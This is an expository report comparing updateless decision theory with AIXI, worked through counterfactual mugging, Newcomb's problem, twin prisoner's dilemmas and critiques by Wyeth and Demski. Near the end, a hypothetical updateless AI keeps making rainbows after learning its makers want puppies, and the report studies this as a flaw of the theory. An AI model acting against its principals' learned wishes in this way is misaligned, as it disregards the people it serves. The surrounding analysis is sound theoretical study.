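Copy 1 needs to know what would follow if S returned A on input 1, and this depends on what S returns on input 2. Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. Either choice then seems to win nothing, which is wrong because the game can be won.

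Now suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, and S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options seem to lead to $10, so copy 1 is indifferent and might as well choose A. Copy 2 runs the same code, finds the same tie, and also chooses A, so they get nothing. They would do better by tossing coins, because they would then choose differently half the time and expect $5 each.

UDT 1.0 could still win if its mathematical intuition predicted that A wins and B loses on input 1, and that B wins and A loses on input 2. Copy 1 would then choose A, copy 2 would choose B, and both predictions of a win would come true. But whoever wrote those probabilities would already have solved the game. The mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general procedure that works from the world program, and nothing in this world program favours A over B for copy 1.

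The weakness would remain even with better tie-breaking. In a version with different payouts, each copy gets $20 if copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and $10 if they do the reverse. If each copy expects the other to follow the $10 arrangement, it does best by following it too, because changing its output alone would leave both with nothing. The pair then earns half of what it could.

### Choosing the whole mapping

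In UDT 1.1, Dai's repair, the algorithm works out the consequences of every mapping from inputs to outputs that it could implement and picks the best mapping. It then looks up the output for the input it has received, which it has ignored until this point. A 2009 comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already suggested something similar. In that version, S returns the entry for X from the table that S's creator would write, given unlimited time, with the best output for every possible input.

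The game with labels has four mappings:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 | $0 |
| B | B | $0 | $0 |
| A | B | $10 | $20 |
| B | A | $10 | $20 |

Two mappings tie for best, but the tie is harmless because both copies search the same list in the same order and so settle on the same mapping, say A for 1 and B for 2. Each copy then looks up its own label, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. With the $20 and $10 payouts there is no tie, and both copies pick the better mapping.

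The agents need different labels because if both received the same input, every mapping would give them the same output, and no deterministic choice could win. They also need the same code. Suppose two programmers write the agents separately, and Omega labels them with a spade and a club. If one agent lists spades first and the other lists clubs first, they could break the tie in opposite ways and lose. Dai concluded that if logical links between decisions aren't always enough to coordinate two copies of one program, they may not be enough to produce a fair outcome between agents with different code and different preferences.

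McAllister's formula for UDT 1.1 is shorter than the one for UDT 1.0:

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\;U(E)$$

Here f is a whole mapping, or policy, and EU(f) is its expected utility. E and U(E) mean the same as before, but M(f, E) is now the probability that the world programs run as E describes if the algorithm implements all of f. In the game with labels, M assigns probability 1 to the row of the table that matches f and 0 to the other three, so each mapping's expected utility is the total in the last column of its row.

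The formula no longer includes the input X, so the algorithm can find the best policy, f*, before any input arrives. As long as it stores f*, it never has to calculate another expected utility. AlephNeil similarly describes the theory as choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility under the prior rather than the posterior.

When the utility function splits into separate terms, as it usually does, the formula becomes

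$$EU(f)=\sum_i w_i\sum_{E_i} M_i(f,E_i)\;u_i(E_i)$$

where Mᵢ(f, Eᵢ) is the probability that world program Pᵢ runs as Eᵢ describes. In the grid from the start of the report, the inner sum fills in a cell and the outer sum adds up the weighted row.

Choosing whole policies makes the search much longer. With 2 actions and 10 possible inputs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, because each input can be assigned either action. With 20 possible inputs, there are 1,048,576. Choosing separately for each input would mean comparing only 20 pairs of input and output in the 10-input case. The number of possible inputs also grows quickly with the number of observations. A record of ten yes-or-no observations can take 1,024 forms, and the number of policies for responding to those records has 309 digits. Each policy also needs its own row of answers from the mathematical intuition.

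### UDT beside AIXI

AIXI has at least as many policies as UDT. Unlike AIXI, UDT has no sequence of percepts to forecast, no reward channel and no step that revises weights. M assigns probabilities to histories of entire worlds and gives no special role to the agent's next observation. The absence of a reward channel was deliberate, since *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* includes the problem of formulating something like AIXI that cares about an external world instead of only its sensory inputs. In UDT, the world program also includes the agent's own hardware, which is why *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* argues that a paperclip-making UDT agent, unlike AIXI, probably wouldn't take its own processor apart for the silicon.

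## What the world may depend on: past actions or the whole policy

AIXI updates and UDT doesn't, but this is only half of the difference between them. As the lever example showed, AIXI does just as well if it chooses its whole policy in advance. Its policy is already the best by its own prior, and UDT picks policies by the same standard.

AIXI's hypotheses are environments that can respond to anything the agent has done, but not to what it would have done in a history that didn't happen. UDT's world programs can respond to both because they can run the agent's algorithm on any input, including one the agent never receives.

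### When updating makes no difference

The argument about the two levers works for every environment of AIXI's kind, and the general proof is short. Let π be the policy with the highest expected total reward by the prior, V(π), and let *h* be any history that π can reach. Split the total into the reward expected after *h* and the reward expected everywhere else, both before *h* is complete and in other branches:

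$$V(\pi)=N(\pi)+\xi(h)\,F(\pi\mid h)$$

Here ξ(h) is the probability that the prior mixture assigns to the percepts in *h*, given the actions in *h*. F(π | h) is the expected future reward after *h*, calculated with the updated weights. N(π) is everything else.

Now let π′ be a policy that does something different after *h* and is otherwise identical to π.

1. N(π′) equals N(π). Outside the branch that follows *h*, both policies take the same actions. The percepts there depend only on past percepts and the actions taken, so they have the same probabilities too.
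2. ξ(h) is the same for both policies, because *h* is over before they differ.
3. The difference V(π′) − V(π) is therefore ξ(h) × (F(π′ | h) − F(π | h)). It can't be above zero, because π is the best policy. Since ξ(h) is positive, F(π′ | h) can't be higher than F(π | h).

So after *h*, no change of plan looks better under the updated weights, and the agent has no reason to abandon the policy it chose at the start. The same is true of a UDT agent whose world programs follow this rule, as in Dai's urn example.

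The proof depends on step 1. If percepts in other branches could depend on what the agent would do after *h*, then N could change with the policy. The best policy might then lower F to raise N. An agent that updates would abandon that policy once it reached *h*, because it would then maximize only F.

### Counterfactual mugging

Step 1 fails in Nesov's coin problem. Omega, the predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and you must decide whether to pay.

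Dai's program in *Towards a New Decision Theory* starts the agent with $100. If Omega always predicts correctly, the two policies lead to the following outcomes.

| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A UDT agent pays because what S returns on the input "heads" affects the balance on both sides of the coin. On tails, the world program runs a routine that predicts that output. Each side keeps its weight of one half. Omega doesn't have to predict very accurately. If it predicts correctly with probability *p*, paying averages 50 + 5,000*p* dollars and refusing averages 5,100 − 5,000*p*, so paying is better whenever *p* is above 0.505.

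Many people feel that paying can't be right, because the coin has landed, the tails world isn't going to happen, and the agent that pays is $100 poorer. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* describes a UDT agent as willing to pay a tax in this universe for a hypothetical benefit in another, and argues for building agents that update at least until they know more than we do. But anyone who could choose beforehand which kind of agent to be would choose the one that pays. Both sides accept the arithmetic and disagree about whether the agent, after the toss, should still judge its choice as it would have before.

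*Embedded Agency* describes an equivalent problem without Omega, a card game between two ordinary players. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that it is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents if Bob's probability stays at one half. But Bob reasons well about Alice. If her policy is to show low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar each time she draws a high one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card costs 25. A UDT agent chooses the policy with the lower average cost, so it hides the low card.

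AIXI refuses to pay Omega if it plays only once. Suppose that its first percept shows the coin, and let *q* be the probability, by AIXI's prior, that tails brings the $10,000. No environment in its mixture can make *q* depend on the answer to Omega's request, because on tails the agent never gives an answer. The two policies are then worth

Pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000*q*)

Refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000*q*)

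Refusing is worth $50 more whatever *q* is. All of these probabilities are priors, assigned before the toss. AIXI would plan to refuse before it saw the coin, so it still wouldn't pay if it didn't update.

Giving it Dai's program as a hypothesis wouldn't be enough either. An agent that knew the program but updated on "heads" would drop the tails world, compare ending with $0 if it pays to ending with $100 if it doesn't, and refuse. The agent pays only if its hypotheses let the world depend on its policy and it keeps the tails world in the calculation.

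AIXI could pay if it had a way to bind itself. Suppose that before the toss it can sign a contract that forces it to hand over the $100 on heads. The signing comes before both branches, so an environment can make the tails payment depend on it. If AIXI believed it was in such an environment, it would sign.

### Playing against Omega every day

Repetition has a similar effect, because AIXI's earlier answers become part of its history. Suppose Omega tosses the coin every day and AIXI remembers the results. AIXI would consider a short program in which Omega pays on tails if the agent paid the last time the coin landed heads. For an agent with steady habits, this rule gives the same results as a true prediction.

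Under this rule, paying $100 today buys $10,000 on every tails until the next heads. On average there is one such tails, unless the game is about to end, so AIXI would pay. It would stop on the last day, when no tosses remain. An Omega that really predicted AIXI would foresee this and pay nothing if the last toss came up tails, contrary to AIXI's prediction. If a UDT agent knows the program, it pays on the last day too.

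AIXI might also never start paying. If it has always refused, it has been asked to pay every time the coin landed heads and received nothing every time it landed tails. It then has no evidence that paying would change anything, so its first payment has to be an experiment. If paying once would lead to a single $10,000 payout, the experiment is worth $100 only when AIXI gives more than 1% of its weight to environments that reward payment.

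### Nesov's list, and Newcomb's problem

In 2011 Nesov listed several problems that AIXI gets wrong. AIXI would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging because it updates. Two identical AIXI agents would defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. There was no reason to think AIXI would reliably take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the world contained many copies of the agent, AIXI would count the same world many times.

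The verdict on counterfactual mugging is correct for a single game, but the reason given is incomplete, because AIXI would refuse to pay even if it didn't update. The other three verdicts need more care.

Newcomb's problem is the least clear case. UDT takes one box if the predictor is reliable, while AIXI has a reputation for taking both. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, a forum post defending the theory, describes AIXI as a causal decision theorist, meaning an agent that judges an action only by what it causes. Such an agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is already inside them.

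But AIXI doesn't know what is already in the boxes or when it was put there. It sees the money only after it has chosen, and its environments may respond to the latest action. They include a program that pays $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, as well as a program that fixes the contents first and ignores the choice.

Suppose AIXI gives the first kind of environment a total weight of *w* and the second kind the rest. In the second kind, taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. In the first kind, taking one is worth $999,000 more. AIXI takes one box if

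999,000*w* > 1,000 × (1 − *w*),

which means that *w* only has to be above 0.001. Whether it is depends on the prior and on AIXI's past. A long history of ordinary boxes, whose contents had nothing to do with how many AIXI opened, would push *w* down. Nesov's own explanation was similar, that the decision would depend on how many hypotheses of each kind there were.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) points out that Newcomb's problem is a standard reinforcement learning problem if the predictor forecasts the agent's action with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. AIXI can then learn it through repetition, like any other such problem. Suppose AIXI compares the hypothesis that the prize always matches the choice with the hypothesis that the box is full half the time at random. Each time the prize matches the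 choice, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis double, so ten such rounds multiply them by 1,024.

If AIXI always takes one box, it can't rule out the hypothesis that the box is always full, whatever it chooses. AIXI can test this by taking both boxes once. If the prize depends on the choice, the test costs $999,000. If the box is always full, AIXI gains $1,000 in this round and in every later one. With equal weights on the two hypotheses, the test is worth making when at least 1,000 rounds are left. If AIXI finds the box empty, it rules out the always-full hypothesis and goes back to taking one box.

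The lesson can be wrong for agents that do randomise. Bell and colleagues studied a version in which the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of its random choices. The predictor fills one of the two boxes with a probability equal to the agent's chance of taking only that box. Taking only that box gives a reward of 10 if it is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both gives 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty. An agent that always takes one box averages 10 a round, and one that always takes both averages 5. Yet under any fixed policy, the average reward is 5 higher in rounds where the agent takes both boxes than in rounds where it takes one.

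Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the higher estimate. They proved that if such a learner keeps trying both actions and its policy converges, it can converge only to always taking both boxes, which is the worst policy available. Its estimates accurately describe what each action earns under the current policy, but it would need estimates of what it would earn by changing that policy.

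*Embedded Agency* gives the more familiar example of a person applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. Someone who stole once, at random, might get away with it and conclude that stealing is a good strategy, but the interviewer would never hire someone who planned to steal.

AIXI avoids this particular problem because it doesn't need to randomise. Its policy and history together determine its action, so predicting the policy is as good as predicting the action.

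### Twins and copies

The twin prisoner's dilemma separates the theories more sharply. UDT cooperates, because its one output settles both moves.

An AIXI hypothesis may also contain an approximate copy of the agent, though not an exact one, because no program can reproduce AIXI. But AIXI compares its options by changing the action on the tape that the environment reads. The copy is part of the environment program and computes its move from its own inputs, so its move stays the same when AIXI considers cooperating instead of defecting.

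Suppose the copy cooperates with probability *c*. With the earlier payouts, cooperating is worth 3*c* dollars and defecting is worth 1 + 4*c*, so defecting is better for every *c*. Nesov was right about a single game in which AIXI models its twin this way.

AIXI could also consider an environment in which the twin's move matches its own. For AIXI to cooperate, that hypothesis would have to be much more credible than the corresponding one in Newcomb's problem, because the possible gain is smaller relative to the possible loss. If AIXI otherwise thinks the twin is equally likely to cooperate or defect, it cooperates only if it gives the matching hypothesis a weight above 3/7, or about 43%.

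Identical agents that play repeatedly and receive identical percepts will always make the same move. If they both always defect, though, their results are equally consistent with each facing a twin that defects whatever happens. To rule out that twin, one of them has to try cooperating. The other will then cooperate in the same round, and both will get $3. Nothing guarantees that they will try this. Neither AIXI has the other in its mixture, so the convergence results for AIXI don't cover their game.

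Nesov's remaining complaint was about the number of copies. A program in AIXI's mixture has to print the percepts of one agent. If it does this by simulating a whole world, it also needs instructions for finding that agent. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a world contains one copy of the agent or 1,000, and the instructions for finding each copy are equally long. The world with 1,000 copies then enters the mixture 1,000 times, once for each copy.

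Now suppose every copy is offered a deal that pays $500 if it is the only one and costs $1 if it is one of 1,000. At even odds, the deal gains about $250 on average. At odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of there being 1,000 copies, it loses about 50 cents on average, so AIXI turns it down.

It is less obvious that AIXI is making a mistake. A UDT agent that cared about the total money held by all copies would also turn the deal down, since it would weigh a gain of $500 against a loss of $1,000. One that cared about the average per copy would accept. Whoever writes the UDT agent's utility function makes this choice, but in AIXI it depends on how many bits it takes to single out a copy, which seems strange. If singling out one of the 1,000 takes ten extra bits, each program gets 1/1,024 of the weight and the effect almost disappears.

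### Causal and evidential agents that act more than once

AIXI's verdict on a single Newcomb's problem is unsettled because somebody first has to say how likely each percept is after each action. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, made this point about any theory that separates the agent from the world. They gave the world a hidden state, *s*, that may influence both the agent's action and what it sees. In Newcomb's problem *s* is the content of the closed box. There are then two ways to work out the probability of a percept *e* after an action *a*:

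$$\text{evidential: }\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)\qquad\qquad \text{causal: }\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

An evidential agent treats its own action as a clue about the hidden state. If the box is full half the time and the predictor is 99% accurate, the evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. A causal agent gives the box an even chance of being full whatever it does, so it expects $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from both.

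Everitt and colleagues extended both rules to agents that act repeatedly. The evidential rule splits in two, because the agent can treat either its next action or its entire future policy as evidence. They proved that the causal rule doesn't split. A causal agent makes the same predictions about the next percept whether it considers its next action or its whole policy, because it treats neither as evidence about the hidden state. They then ran the two evidential agents and the causal agent on five problems.

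| Problem | Next action as a clue | Whole policy as a clue | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb with a look inside | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't care about looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't stroke it | Doesn't stroke it | Strokes it |
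| Kitten and doctor | Sees the doctor, doesn't stroke it | Skips the doctor, doesn't stroke it | Sees the doctor, strokes it |

Signing the contract costs $300,000, and the agent must then pay a $2,000 fine if it takes both boxes. If the causal agent can sign before the prediction is made, it does so to make itself predictably take one box. The evidential agents would take one box even without the contract.

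The kitten problems are a version of the smoking lesion problem. A parasite makes people fond of cats, so stroking a kitten is evidence of having the parasite but doesn't cause it. In the last problem, a doctor can test for the parasite and remove it for a fee. The agent that treats its whole policy as evidence may never meet a kitten, but it notes that it wouldn't stroke one, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the appointment.

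The version in which the agent can look inside the closed box is the most useful for understanding UDT. Both evidential agents avoid looking, because they know they would take both boxes once they saw the contents. Treating the whole policy as evidence doesn't help, because the agent still updates on what it sees, and after that its choice reveals nothing more about the box. A UDT agent can look without harm. Its best policy is to take only the closed box even when it sees the million, because that policy gets the box filled.

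AIXI is closest to the causal agent, because it never updates its weights on its own actions. Unlike the causal agent, it can count anything that reliably follows an action as an effect of that action, even a payout that really came from a prediction, as long as the percept arrives after the action. If AIXI sees a full box before choosing, no AIXI environment can make that percept depend on the choice.

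Everitt and colleagues concluded that neither the causal nor the evidential approach was the final answer. Both ignore the logical link between two agents that run the same source code. UDT was meant to capture that link, but in 2015 they thought that nobody had yet explicitly formalised the theory.

### How often the world depends on a policy

If such cases almost never arise, AIXI's limitation may not matter much. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* takes roughly this view of agents whose code is open to inspection. It compares them to patients whose doctor will cure them only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. Most people would fail this test, and nobody would blame the failure on their decision theory.

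Everitt and colleagues thought that problems like Newcomb's were fairly common. Employers try to predict whether a candidate is trustworthy, and people try to predict whether their spouse will be faithful. Such predictions can matter even when they are poor. With Newcomb's original sums, taking one box is better on the evidential calculation if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

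Bell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving gives better results. The manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars always give way, and start cutting them off. The earlier comparison missed this effect because other drivers couldn't tell when the car would be careful.

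AIXI could handle much of this, because people usually predict others from their past actions. An ordinary AIXI environment can include drivers who bully a car that has given way a hundred times. But it can't express a prediction based on something other than past behaviour, such as the agent's code or an exact copy of it. Such predictions are rare among people but much easier to arrange with software.

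Another reply in the forum post is that a predictor will usually have to simulate the agent to find out what it does. An agent that can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation then has an ordinary causal reason to take one box, since it may be the simulation whose choice fills the box. The post marks this claim with a question mark, and the claim does seem to need the extra assumption that a simulated agent cares about money the original will receive. UDT's utility function can include that money, but AIXI cares about its own future rewards, and it will receive none if the simulation ends after the choice.

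### Where the agent ends and the world begins

A predictor can study the agent because the agent is physical, which also means the agent can break. AIXI's formalism leaves this out. As Wyeth and Hutter describe it, AIXI assumes that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

AIXI can still represent many kinds of damage. If its camera breaks, a program that prints black images will fit its observations. If someone swaps the wires to its arms, so that "left" now moves the right arm, AIXI can learn the new wiring as part of its environment. It can also represent something like death, as an environment that stops producing percepts and so gives no more reward.

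AIXI can't represent damage to the part of itself that chooses, which is why the robot in the irradiated rooms would never learn to stay out of them. If a fall would make the machine choose badly from then on, AIXI would still plan as if it would choose well afterward, so it would underestimate the harm of falling.

Critics also raise the anvil problem. They argue that a robot running an approximation of AIXI would drop an anvil on its own computer without hesitation, because it gives no weight to the possibility that its thinking happens there. This is probably too strong, since AIXI might have learned that heavy objects near that computer lead to less reward. But it might also have had no occasion to learn this, and learning it by experiment could destroy the computer. Any agent that learns purely by trial has the same problem.

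*Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* argues that a small modification to AIXI might be enough. People got by for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies, and they had evolved to feel pain, which helped stop them damaging themselves. The comparison makes a patch seem plausible, but pain works because animals had already evolved to avoid harmful things, a process in which many of them died. Some variants of AIXI instead predict their own actions along with their percepts.

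UDT needs no special treatment for an anvil destroying the agent's computer. A world program in which the anvil falls stops running S from that point on, and the utility function scores what follows, as it would any other consequence. But someone has to specify where in the world program the agent is. A toy program has a line that calls S, but the laws of physics don't, and recognising that some arrangement of atoms computes S is itself a hard problem.

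Dai thought UDT had largely dealt with the boundary. Mathematical facts have physical consequences. Fermat's last theorem, for instance, lets you predict that no computer searching for a counterexample will find one. The output of a decision algorithm is also a mathematical fact, so an agent that reasons about the consequences of its output needs no separate theory to connect its experiences to its hardware.

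In a forum exchange with Dai, Yudkowsky found this exciting but said it was not a full solution. His first reservation was that the UDT equation he used chose a map from sequences of sense data to actions, so it took for granted what counts as sense data. The same information can reach an agent in different encodings. A good mathematical intuition should infer that a policy for one encoding implies the matching policy for another, but nobody had one.

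He also listed questions that UDT left open. What is the prior over universes? How does the agent identify the processes in a universe that compute the same thing as itself? How does it reason with a model smaller than the world, without simulating every atom? And how does it modify itself, given that it is made of parts?

Dai agreed that the prior was unsolved, but hoped that a good theory of logical uncertainty might handle reasoning at several levels and self-reference. Yudkowsky was sceptical, and compared this to hoping that the one true prior would follow from the rules of probability.

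Dai also thought sensory input posed no difficulty, because a pre-processor could turn the sensor readings into some digital format and UDT could choose the best map from those inputs to outputs. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the agent added a new sensor. Adding a second yes-or-no sensor increases the number of possible records of ten readings from 1,024 to 1,048,576, and the old policy has no entries for the new records. One could describe the upgraded machine as a successor that the first agent builds, but then the first agent needs grounds for trusting it, which was another open problem. Overall, Yudkowsky judged that UDT had possibly reduced one aspect of one aspect of the problem to something that was itself unsolved.

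## What it means for each agent to learn

An updateless agent never revises its prior, but it can still respond to evidence, though people sometimes assume otherwise. In a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky wrote that learning, for such an agent, is just reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that the agent can make its actions depend on new information, and that it does so whenever this is best according to its prior.

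### Learning as part of a policy

An agent pulls twice, choosing each time between the two levers from earlier. Lever A pays with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.2 in environment 2, and lever B pays with probability 0.5 in both. An updateless agent can list all eight policies (two possible first pulls times four ways of responding to the result) and score each one using the prior weight of one half on each environment.

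| First pull | Second pull if the first paid | Second pull if it did not | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | 1.54 | 0.64 | **1.09** |
| A | A | A | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| A | B | B | 1.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A | B | A | 1.36 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| B | A | A | 1.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| B | B | B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | A | B | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| B | B | A | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

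The highest-scoring policy is "A, then A if it paid, otherwise B", with the same score of 1.09 that AIXI expected. An agent that follows it tries A, looks at the result and chooses its next action accordingly. The table doesn't contain the revised weights of 0.8 and 0.2 that AIXI needed to reach this behaviour.

Dai's urn example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* illustrates the same point with predictions. An urn holds five red and five white balls. A world program draws them one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, it calls S with the colours so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. The score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour that came up. A prediction of 0.5 therefore scores −1, and a correct prediction made with certainty scores 0. S's goal is the highest average total score over all possible orders of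 the balls.

Consider what S should return after two reds. Two-ninths of the orders begin that way, and in three-eighths of those the third ball is red. If S returns *p* on this history, the contribution to its average score is

$$\tfrac{2}{9}\left[\tfrac{3}{8}\log_2 p+\tfrac{5}{8}\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

which is highest when *p* is 3/8, or 0.375. An agent that updated would replace the 2/9 with 1 and, as with the levers, get the same answer. The same reasoning works for every other history, so the best policy is always to return the number of red balls left divided by the total left. Dai printed one run of the program:

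| Draw | Red and white balls left | Prediction for red | Colour drawn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 5 | 0.500 | Red | −1.00 |
| 2 | 4 and 5 | 0.444 | Red | −1.17 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | 0.375 | White | −0.68 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0.429 | White | −0.81 |
| 5 | 3 and 3 | 0.500 | Red | −1.00 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | 0.400 | Red | −1.32 |
| 7 | 1 and 3 | 0.250 | Red | −2.00 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 and 3 | 0 | White | 0 |

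The total is log₂(1/252), or −7.98, for any order of the colours, because all 252 arrangements are equally likely. Always returning 0.5 scores −10. S can do better than that without knowing Bayes's rule. Dai suggests it could generate random tables of predictions, work out the average score of each, and keep the best one.

### Worlds that the evidence has ruled out

The urn calculation was easy because S's answer after two reds affected only the score in orders that begin with two reds. Suppose we change the program so that, whenever the first ball is white, it examines S and adds one point to the score if S *would* have returned 0.9 after two reds.

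Returning 0.9 after two reds is a bad forecast. It loses about 1.18 points on average in the two-ninths of orders that begin that way, or 0.26 points overall. But the policy of returning 0.9 gains a point in the half of orders that begin with white, or 0.5 points overall, so it is now the best policy. An agent that updated would give the white-first orders no weight after seeing two reds, and would return 0.375.

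The updateless agent can tell that two red balls have come out. If you offered it a side bet that had no effect on the bonus, it would bet as though the chance of another red were 0.375. It outputs 0.9 because it chooses its outputs for their results across a range of worlds, including some it knows it isn't in.

AIXI can't do this, because an environment that its percepts have refuted never affects another decision.

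Counterfactual mugging is the standard example of a problem in which a possible world still matters after the evidence has ruled it out. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a repeated version that tests whether an agent will keep paying. Omega tosses a coin once, and it lands heads. Omega then comes back every week and asks for $100. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have come every week with $10,000, provided that you would have paid that week on heads.

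A UDT agent pays in the first week, as it would in the one-off game. The calculation is the same every week, so by the hundredth the agent has paid $10,000. Demski expects many readers who were happy to pay at first to feel foolish by then.

### The case against building updateless agents

Cole Wyeth, who researches agents like AIXI, thinks people shouldn't want to build a UDT agent. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Wyeth observes that a prior is a set of mistaken beliefs unless it captures something about reality. Any agent with a bad enough prior may go wrong forever. Wyeth expects agents that update from reasonable priors to come to agree in practice as they see more evidence. That reassurance doesn't extend to a UDT agent, because it judges every choice by its original prior.

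The problem gets worse as the prior gets earlier. An updateless agent acts as if it had made all the commitments that its earlier self would have wanted. Wyeth spent a week asking researchers in the field how much earlier that self should be, and found that they disagreed. On the strongest view, the commitments should date from before the agent existed, in case somebody reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. Such an agent would choose its commitments knowing only what pure reason can establish about the universe.

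A milder version of UDT would start from a time when the agent knew the basic facts about its world. But the agent could then make its commitments at that time, without needing a special decision theory. Wyeth argues that no real agent can think through every possible commitment at once, and that UDT may be a theory about agents with limited computing power.

Wyeth reads Dai's theory as keeping the agent's original beliefs about mathematics as well as those about the world, which is a further problem if the mathematical beliefs are mistaken. Demski describes a version of the weekly mugging in which Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on the digit, then calculates it and finds that it is the one for which Omega collects. If the agent keeps to its original odds, it goes on paying $5,200 a year for the sake of a world in which π is a different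 number. Unlike a coin, which might have landed the other way, the digit was uncertain only because the agent hadn't calculated it.

"I just would not build a robot that way," Wyeth concludes.

Wyeth adds in a second post that even if such an agent succeeded, its prior would never move towards our beliefs, and we would lose whatever it gave up for universes we know aren't ours.

Defenders of UDT usually answer that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to stop updating, so we may as well build it that way from the start. Wyeth agrees that, before a coin toss, such an agent would want to bind itself to pay Omega. But this is only a reason to stop updating on *future* evidence, not to discard what the agent has already learned.

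The defenders' argument also assumes that a UDT agent would choose not to modify itself, a property researchers call *tiling*. Demski wrote in 2024 that nobody had proved it for UDT. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for several versions of the theory. Such results can support the claim that an updateless agent would stay updateless, but they don't address Wyeth's complaint, since an agent could preserve a bad prior as reliably as a good one.

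Wyeth's alternative is an evidential agent that uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy and then commits to it. It would take one box in Newcomb's problem if it had anticipated the problem. Wyeth admits that this agent could have the same trouble as UDT if it were free to rewrite itself at the moment of its creation, when it knew almost nothing. The remedy is to withhold that freedom until the agent has learned enough. Wyeth also leaves open the possibility of solving the problem within UDT by using a prior that makes nearly every commitment look bad until the agent is well informed, but nobody has yet described such a prior.

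### Open-minded updatelessness

Demski has worked on updateless theories for years and agrees with much of this. In the 2024 post, Demski points out that when people say UDT "solves" counterfactual mugging, they give the agent a prior that matches the description of the problem, without saying so. A real agent would have to learn that it was facing Omega. It would need a broad prior to learn this, and nothing else in that prior could be allowed to interfere with its choice.

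The last condition is demanding. Suppose the agent's prior gives even odds to being born on Earth or in Lizard World, where the inhabitants admire updating and richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse to pay Omega on Earth. The agent is born on Earth and can see that no lizards are in charge. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 on average to the agent on Earth, so a UDT agent still refuses if the lizards' reward is worth more than that. If Lizard World had a prior weight of only 1%, a reward of about $490,000 would be enough.

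In the comments, a reader asked why this was a special problem for UDT. The reader pointed out that an ordinary Bayesian might give a high prior to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed that this was also a problem, but thought UDT was significantly worse off. No observation during life counts against the god, so both kinds of agent keep that hypothesis. Looking out of the window is enough to refute Lizard World, but the UDT agent keeps taking it into account, while the Bayesian does not.

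Another reader suggested that for every world that rewards a policy, there may be one that punishes it, so the effects could cancel out. Demski conceded overstating the case but didn't expect everything to cancel.

A third exchange was about an AI that has to learn what its makers value. Suppose it thinks they are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and it will find out which. Making rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and making puppies, which is harder, is worth 90 if they value puppies. The policy of making whatever they turn out to value scores 95 on average, against 50 for always making rainbows, so a UDT agent chooses the first policy and learns as it should.

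Demski then supposed that people who value rainbows also care just as much about the rainbows made in the world where people value puppies, and vice versa. Always making rainbows now scores 100, because in the half of cases where people value rainbows, it satisfies them twice over. Making whatever people value still scores 95, so the agent makes rainbows even after learning that its makers want puppies. Demski calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbours", and they are hard to exclude from a broad prior.

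#### Eventual learning

Demski's proposed condition, *eventual learning*, allows an agent to be updateless about recent evidence but not about old evidence. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ what the prior would become after updating on everything up to time *n*. At time *t*, the agent acts as a UDT agent would if its prior were

$$P_{f(t)},\qquad\text{where } f(t)\text{ never decreases and grows without limit.}$$

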